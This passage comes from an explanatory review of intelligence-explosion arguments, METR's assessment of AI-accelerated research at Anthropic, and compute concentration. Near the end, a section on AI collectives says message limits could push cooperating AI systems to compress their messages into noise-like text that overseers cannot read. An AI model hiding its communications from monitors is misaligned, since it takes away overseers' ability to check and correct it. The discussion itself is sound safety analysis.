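So the same 27 data points support both sides, and they are also unreliable. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. They warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%.

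### Where past software progress came from

Everyone in this argument relies on measurements of how fast AI software has improved. In a 2026 newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that those measurements mean what people thought. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, the software behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, should be about a million times as efficient as the software behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two designs don't look that different.

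Better data could explain part of the gap. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. Now they filter it heavily and add text written by other models. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute (not counting the compute used to train the larger model).

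The other part may come from ideas that bring large gains only at large scale. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times that size. Extended to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain from this and later improvements exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from just two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers may therefore have been getting larger gains from a few old ideas as their computers grew, even though they seemed to be finding new ones all the time. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, though, so the last five powers of ten are extrapolation.

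Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea. In it, capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

These findings have mixed implications for the odds of an explosion. Earlier estimates of the returns to research were based on software improving threefold a year, which is about 1.6 doublings. The corrected figure, tenfold, is 3.3 doublings, which alone roughly doubles the estimated returns and makes an explosion look more likely. But the earlier estimates also included progress that larger training runs, rather than research, may have produced, which makes an explosion look less likely. AI capabilities kept improving over the year before Ho wrote, without much growth in training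 compute, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason. If AI systems could make better training data themselves, they might get around the shortage of chips.

Data could run short. AI might need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought considered this possibility and doubted that it would stop an explosion from accelerating.

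Ho and Davidson disagree about compute bottlenecks much less than their arguments suggest. Ho now thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than before and expects compute to be a strong limit, but still gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson, who argues the opposite side, gives nearly the same outcome a 10–40% chance.

### Training time and work that is hard to check

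Training each new model takes time, though developers can use part of each software gain to shorten it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would make progress accelerate more slowly without stopping it. The size of the slowdown depends on how long training runs are when AI takes over the research. The simplest version of the analysis assumes they are already short by then. Forethought's spreadsheet model doesn't assume this and gives longer delays. Neither answers Ord's point that the time between model generations probably can't shrink towards zero.

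An intelligence explosion could also slow because models improve most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, and only some AI research is like that. A program can test in minutes whether new code runs a model faster, but finding out whether a new model design is any good may take a huge training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own software that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest.

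Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to just over 50, so training as a whole becomes not quite twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the performance possible, perfecting it can at most double that performance.

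However, AI is getting better at the hard-to-check parts too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared decisions by Claude models and human researchers about what to do next in AI research. Models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. An AI that is good only at narrow optimisation might also stumble on a more general advance, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

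This also bears on Tadepalli's reassuringly high estimate for capability. He measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and calculates that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work left to people. This assumes that people keep the remaining tasks because they are long. The estimate is too high if people instead keep them because nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

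### Experiments in the physical world

Outside computing, experiments take however long they take. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Let i be its intelligence, from 0 to 1, and r the share of available hypotheses that are productive. With probability i the agent picks a productive one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of success on each test is

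i + (1−i) × r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with an intelligence score of 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of choosing a productive one, while an agent with a score of 0.1 has a 0.19 chance. The smarter agent therefore makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two scores. Tests take equally long for both agents. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish its discoveries in a physical domain, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

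Much of this follows from Luuk's model, in which intelligence only affects which hypothesis the agent tests next. A clever scientist can also design a test that answers ten questions at once, run many tests in parallel, or replace some of them with simulation. Still, some waiting will always remain when cells have to grow or a factory has to be built. Luuk accepts that the argument is much weaker for purely digital work, and AI software research is almost entirely digital. The need for physical experiments would slow an AI developing new weapons or building new chip factories more than one improving its own code.

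### The philosophical case against rapid growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a broader argument. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI might reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that it would then keep accelerating until it was several orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He says that this is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it.

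Good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the process but not the last tenth, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. Physical limits also slow progress, as they have with the shrinking of transistors. Huge increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance. The number of transistors on leading chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

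Thorstad also finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer would build a proportionately more intelligent machine, and pointed to the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Plenty of people may have been as intelligent as Turing without being able to design a computer.

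Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are much like the ones above. His point about ideas is less damaging than it seems, because the growth equation already includes it. Research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies kept adding researchers. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers, and whether it supplied enough would depend on λ as well as β. Thorstad also argues that exponential inputs produce only steady gains, but his evidence comes partly from Elo ratings in chess and Go, and the Elo scale is logarithmic, so even exponential gains look steady on it.

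The bigger difficulty for Thorstad's argument is that a disaster might not require runaway growth. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Ten years of AI progress in one year might be a jump of that size, and it could be enough to cause a disaster. His argument works best against people who are confident that growth will continue over many orders of magnitude. That confidence isn't justified, because measured returns to research fall on both sides of 1.

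### Sixty years without confirmation

El Louadi (2025), writing in *Humanity in the Age of AI* at the end of November 2025, points out that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion since Good described the idea in 1965. Attempts at self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people had come up with every major new design. Spending had risen sharply, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Progress had been smooth, with no sign of a sudden break.

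The sixty years since Good made his argument are mostly irrelevant, because it concerns machines that can design machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, so the argument had been properly tested for only months when El Louadi wrote. Gains on the MMLU benchmark had to shrink as scores approached 100%. The growth equation predicts rising costs when ideas get harder to find, whether or not an explosion follows.

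Some of the other claims now look weaker or were doubtful from the start. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Anthropic says that by September 2026 AI was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. The smooth curve of AI progress has also steepened. The length of task that leading models can complete doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 on, according to METR figures that Tadepalli cites. Rapidly growing spending on chips may account for much of that speedup.

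El Louadi's argument about sustained, autonomous self-improvement is better supported. The 2026 evidence shows AI speeding up research inside companies that are also rapidly adding chips and staff, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if the companies stopped adding them.

### What AI researchers say

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

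People at frontier AI companies and academics disagreed about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path to it through small improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. People at the companies said they had watched objection after objection turn out to be wrong. Academics said their field had a long history of broken promises, and some sceptics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate.

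Compute was the bottleneck researchers mentioned most often, in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen researchers, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them said it is easy to get AI to produce huge numbers of ideas but hard to tell which ones are good.

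The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are also more than a year old, and Claude's results on research decisions are directly relevant to the skill that many of these researchers thought AI would find hardest.

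## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Field and colleagues could only ask researchers what they expected. A year later METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, studied Anthropic's internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research is the main reason.

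### Inside Anthropic's data

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data that outsiders don't normally see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

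The public estimate relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the trend in scores before October 2025 with the trend since. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

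Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's final estimate was "around twice", though it said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

Part of the rise may also be a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models, scored far above its predecessors in early 2026. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Mowshowitz points out that the jump could explain the whole rise if only public models were counted. But the scores of unreleased models kept climbing quickly after the jump, so it cannot explain all of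 the rise.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

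Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

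METR accepts free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It relies on AI companies for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

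In April 2026 the company said that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace, but in August its public report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

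On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But a forecast adds little to METR's measurement. Anthropic knows more about its next models than anyone else does, but it was also about to sell shares to investors who might welcome signs that progress is speeding up.

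### What AI does in the laboratory

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Claude also runs experiments. In a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

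In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On Anthropic's scale, 0% is what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and 100% is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

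Anthropic says large gaps remain in AI's ability to choose what to work on. Mythos Preview was judged to have picked a better next step than human researchers in 64% of 129 test cases, but Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had taken a detour. The judge was another Claude model, which could see how each session ended. The result shows improvement from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

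Mowshowitz writes that METR's findings also fit what OpenAI has been saying. But METR assessed only Anthropic, so its findings can't confirm that OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) examines how much more research the figure could represent.

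Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. If research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double their output.

In that case they would also have no use for more than twice as much code. But Anthropic's engineers add eight times as much, so either much of the new code is worth little or code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might try five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

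Kwa starts from the assumption that the new code is as good as the old. In the simplest standard model, the gain in total output is the gain in code raised to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend on it. With half their time on code, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The answer barely depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well code can replace other work:

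| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend little time writing it. Producing eight times as much code would then require a huge increase in productivity per hour of coding, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller speedup per hour explains the same output.

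The assumption about quality is more doubtful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and a more detailed version of Kwa's model gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain in research. If half of the remaining code were also worthless, the simple formula would give only about a 1.5-fold gain.

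Some useful code also has little to do with research. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes may benefit the company's customers but probably did little to improve the next model.

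Kwa's best estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues think he relies too heavily on his interpretation of one metric. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

### Asking the staff

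Anthropic has also surveyed its employees about how much AI helps them. In a February 2026 risk report, it used the survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a review that May, METR said that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were coarse and framed in a way METR objected to, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion on other evidence, but warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found that autumn.

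In a separate poll in March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI tools than Anthropic's staff have now, and the tools were much worse. METR can no longer easily run such a trial because too many developers want to keep using AI.

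Even an accurate answer about speed can mislead, because people use AI to quickly do tasks they otherwise wouldn't have thought worth doing. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a later survey.

### Do the figures fit together?

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping. Suppose better software and growing training compute each accounted for half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour increases, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour.

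The same assumptions can translate the other estimates of AI's help into overall progress:

| Gain in research labour | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Kwa's estimate) | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 4× (March staff poll) | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3.0× | 2.0× |
| 12× (recent informal staff reports) | 3.5× | 2.2× |

Kwa's estimate and the March poll are both too low to explain a doubling. AI may have become much more helpful by October. Cotra cites informal reports that suggest this, but METR criticised that kind of evidence in May. Something other than AI labour may also have contributed to the doubling.

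The most likely other cause of the speedup is compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more of it as AI made its researchers faster. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only three times the labour if compute also triples. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup once the extra compute is included.

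AI might still be why the extra chips were worth buying. But a feedback loop that needs many more chips in each cycle could not produce a software intelligence explosion, and governments could slow it down more easily.

### From a speedup to a self-sustaining one

METR's findings are good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and reasonable evidence that AI is one of the main causes. Calling the acceleration self-sustaining is a stronger claim, because it requires each gain in AI to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

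If AI made every researcher four times as productive overnight and then never improved, progress would speed up, then slow towards its old pace as the easier ideas ran out. Cotra points out that AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old rate. It could grow through a feedback loop in which better models help to build better models. It could also grow because staff learn to use the models they already have or get more chips from the company, and neither of those depends on the feedback loop.

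Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time. The extrapolation is therefore worth taking seriously, but it relies on about one year of scores, and METR's own analyses of those scores gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace.

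The trend over the next year or two would help distinguish these possibilities. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress has accelerated by comparing a single straight line, lines with a break, and curves that keep getting steeper. METR's main result is a break. On dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, up from about 15. If they gain 29 again next year, the speedup may have happened only once. Gains of 40 points and then 55 would suggest that the pace is still rising, though scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum, so the benchmarks may soon stop measuring progress.

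A steeper curve could still come from faster spending on chips. To show that a loop is self-sustaining, researchers would need to measure how fast software improves after subtracting the effect of extra research compute, and how much each new model raises researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of that productivity gain was still too low for such a loop. METR has seen Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help update that estimate, but they are among the figures Anthropic redacted.

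## Computing power, copies and concentration

A developer's supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run and how many copies of its AI systems can work on the research. Whoever controls the chips, whether a company, a government or an AI system, controls how many copies can do this work.

### From chips to copies

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, compares the tokens that OpenAI's chips could process in a day with the tokens a person gets through:

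- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day.
- GPT-5, its main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Combined with figures on ChatGPT's traffic, this gives about 19 trillion tokens a day.
- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

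This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens match the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate covers only tasks AI can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

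OpenAI has many more chips now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents (each enough chips to match the peak speed of one H100) at the end of 2025, split about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch's earlier estimate implies about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, so each half could run about 13 million workers if newer models need no more compute to run than GPT-5.

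Once a set of chips is running one copy of an AI model, adding several hundred more slows it relatively little. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips. The chips have to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory for each new token, but one reading can serve many conversations at once. In theory, serving 870 short conversations together takes the rack only about 1.5 times as long as serving one. Beyond that number, the chips' capacity for calculation is fully used, so further copies have to share a fixed total output.

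Copies that need a lot of background information take much more computing power to run. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of background. That is enough for 570 million copies running at 35 tokens a second each, about four times the speed of human thought. With 128,000 tokens of background, which is closer to what an AI agent needs on a long project, the same chips could generate 500 million tokens a second, enough for 14 million copies at that speed.

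Better software lets a company run more copies of an AI on the same chips. Forethought's researchers imagine a company with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. They then suppose that software alone delivers six years of AI progress at the recent rate, equivalent to a million times as much compute. The company could then have 30 million AI researchers thinking 120 times as fast as people. Each would be better than the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

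Measured as copies multiplied by speed, the workforce grows 4,000-fold, from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion. The rest of the million-fold gain comes from making each copy more capable. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* similarly projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute by the end of 2027. Both projections are guesses about systems that nobody has built, and the shortage of compute for experiments could leave many of these copies waiting for results.

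### Dai's argument for ever larger firms

Many businesses become more efficient as they grow, yet most stop growing at some point. In a 2019 essay, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai argues that the cost of getting people to work together limits the size of companies. Dai argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can, would remove most of this cost.

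Size brings several advantages. A large firm can spread fixed costs, such as developing a drug, over more customers. Some products, like phone networks, become more useful as more people join. Dai also mentions the gains when monopolies in different industries merge. Suppose one monopoly makes engines and another builds cars with them, production costs nothing, and the number of cars people buy is 100 minus the price. The engine maker earns most by charging 50. The car maker then earns most by charging 75 and selling 25 cars, and the two companies make 1,875 between them. A merged company would charge 50, sell 50 cars and make 2,500, so both the owners and the buyers would gain.

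But people have their own interests, so managers have to check on employees, departments hide problems from one another, and staff put effort into looking good. Dai says this friction grows faster than the number of people involved. As a toy example, suppose each worker adds 100 units of value and each pair of workers loses one unit to friction. A firm of 100 workers has 4,950 pairs, so it's worth 5,050 units. A firm of 200 has 19,900 pairs, so it's worth only 100 units. The best size is about 100 workers. If friction per pair falls to a hundredth of a unit, the best size rises to about 10,000.

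If a company's workers were all AGIs that shared the chief executive's goals, nobody would need to guard against anyone else's private interests. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. Some countries might anticipate this, put all their productive resources under a single AGI, and outcompete the countries that refused.

The argument works for perfectly obedient AI, and it doesn't require different AI systems to combine their aims, which is a separate idea of Dai's. If it's right, ordinary competition could lead to consolidation without any AI stealing or hacking. People might even welcome the consolidation, since each step would make goods cheaper.

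### Do copies behave as one system?

Dai's argument covers only the problems caused by conflicting values. Two copies with identical values still know different things if one manages a warehouse in Rotterdam and the other a factory in Pune. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point against central planning, arguing that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who know local conditions. AI systems could share what they know much faster than people can, but Epoch's figures for Kimi suggest that doing so would reduce their output. Giving each copy 16 times as much background cuts the chips' total output by a factor of 40. A firm made of copies would still have to decide which copies need which information.

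Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if three copies of one model share a blind spot, they may all miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third reviews would add nothing. An attacker who can fool one copy can probably fool the others in the same way. The firm could protect itself by using several different models, but that might bring back some of the conflicts that Dai expects it to avoid.

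The copies might not have the same goals. *AGIs as collectives* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, discusses this and proposes treating a large group of cooperating AI systems as a single "collective AGI". Humans took over the world from chimpanzees because millions of people shared and built up knowledge, since no individual was clever enough to do it alone. A group of AI systems could likewise do things that none of its members could, so tests of a single copy may underestimate what the group can do.

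Ngo thinks such a group would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AGI of equal ability, because its members may have different goals. Copies begin with the same weights but receive different instructions and have different experiences. Even identical aims can conflict if they refer to the copy itself. For example, two copies that each want to finish their own task will compete for chips when there aren't enough for both. However, Ngo warns that competition inside the group could lead it to behave dangerously, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

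A collective might be easier to oversee in one respect, because its members have to send each other messages, which people could read or limit in length. A commenter on Ngo's essay replied that strict limits would encourage the AI systems to compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like random noise. Correcting a collective could be harder than correcting a single AI. If developers reward the whole group for its results, they may not know which members deserve credit. A member that tries a new skill can disrupt the others at first, and it then learns from the lower reward to stop trying.

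So a million copies of one model would probably coordinate much better than a human organisation of the same size, though they would not be a single mind. That is enough to support a weaker version of Dai's argument, in which firms run by AI could grow far larger than today's, even if running everything as one firm turned out to be inefficient.

### Would one firm win?

Even if firms grow larger, a market may still have room for several. In the toy example, easier coordination raises the best size from 100 workers to 10,000 for every company that has the technology. One company could then serve a market that needs 10,000 workers, but a market that needs 100,000 would have room for ten. Dai's more extreme conclusion holds only if the best size is as large as the whole economy.

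If several companies have equally good AI, they all get the same savings and none can easily undercut the others, so the result could be a few giants instead of one. A company with clearly better AI can offer lower prices, buy up its rivals' customers and suppliers, and spend the profits on more chips. Economies of scale would then widen its existing lead. Laws could still stop the leader from buying everything, and owners could refuse to sell, although Dai would answer that countries with such laws might lose to countries without them.

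### Who holds the chips in 2026

Ownership of AI compute is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes how governments' and universities' share of the most powerful AI machines shrank as companies built bigger ones.

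The companies that own the chips often rent them to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. The table gives Epoch's estimates of how much compute each leading developer used in December 2025, and its share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
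| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five developers used well under half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller companies' models, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and other workloads. The developers' share could rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

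Epoch calls this a naive illustration, but Anthropic's spending on compute, at least, is still growing at about that pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it is rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is rising threefold. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as committing the company to between $542 billion and $567 billion in future spending on compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The difference is about the combined size of two items that Forlini describes separately, up to $120.5 billion for chips from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for new data centres.

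Developers also choose how to divide their compute between research and customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly, while most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A company that stopped serving customers could therefore run far more AI researchers within days, but it would give up a lot of money. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

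Much of the compute sits in a small number of very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the three largest in November:

- Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, can supply its computing equipment with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average.
- SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 megawatts. It is nevertheless the largest by computing capacity.
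- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 megawatts.

Microsoft plans to finish a site of about 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin in 2028.

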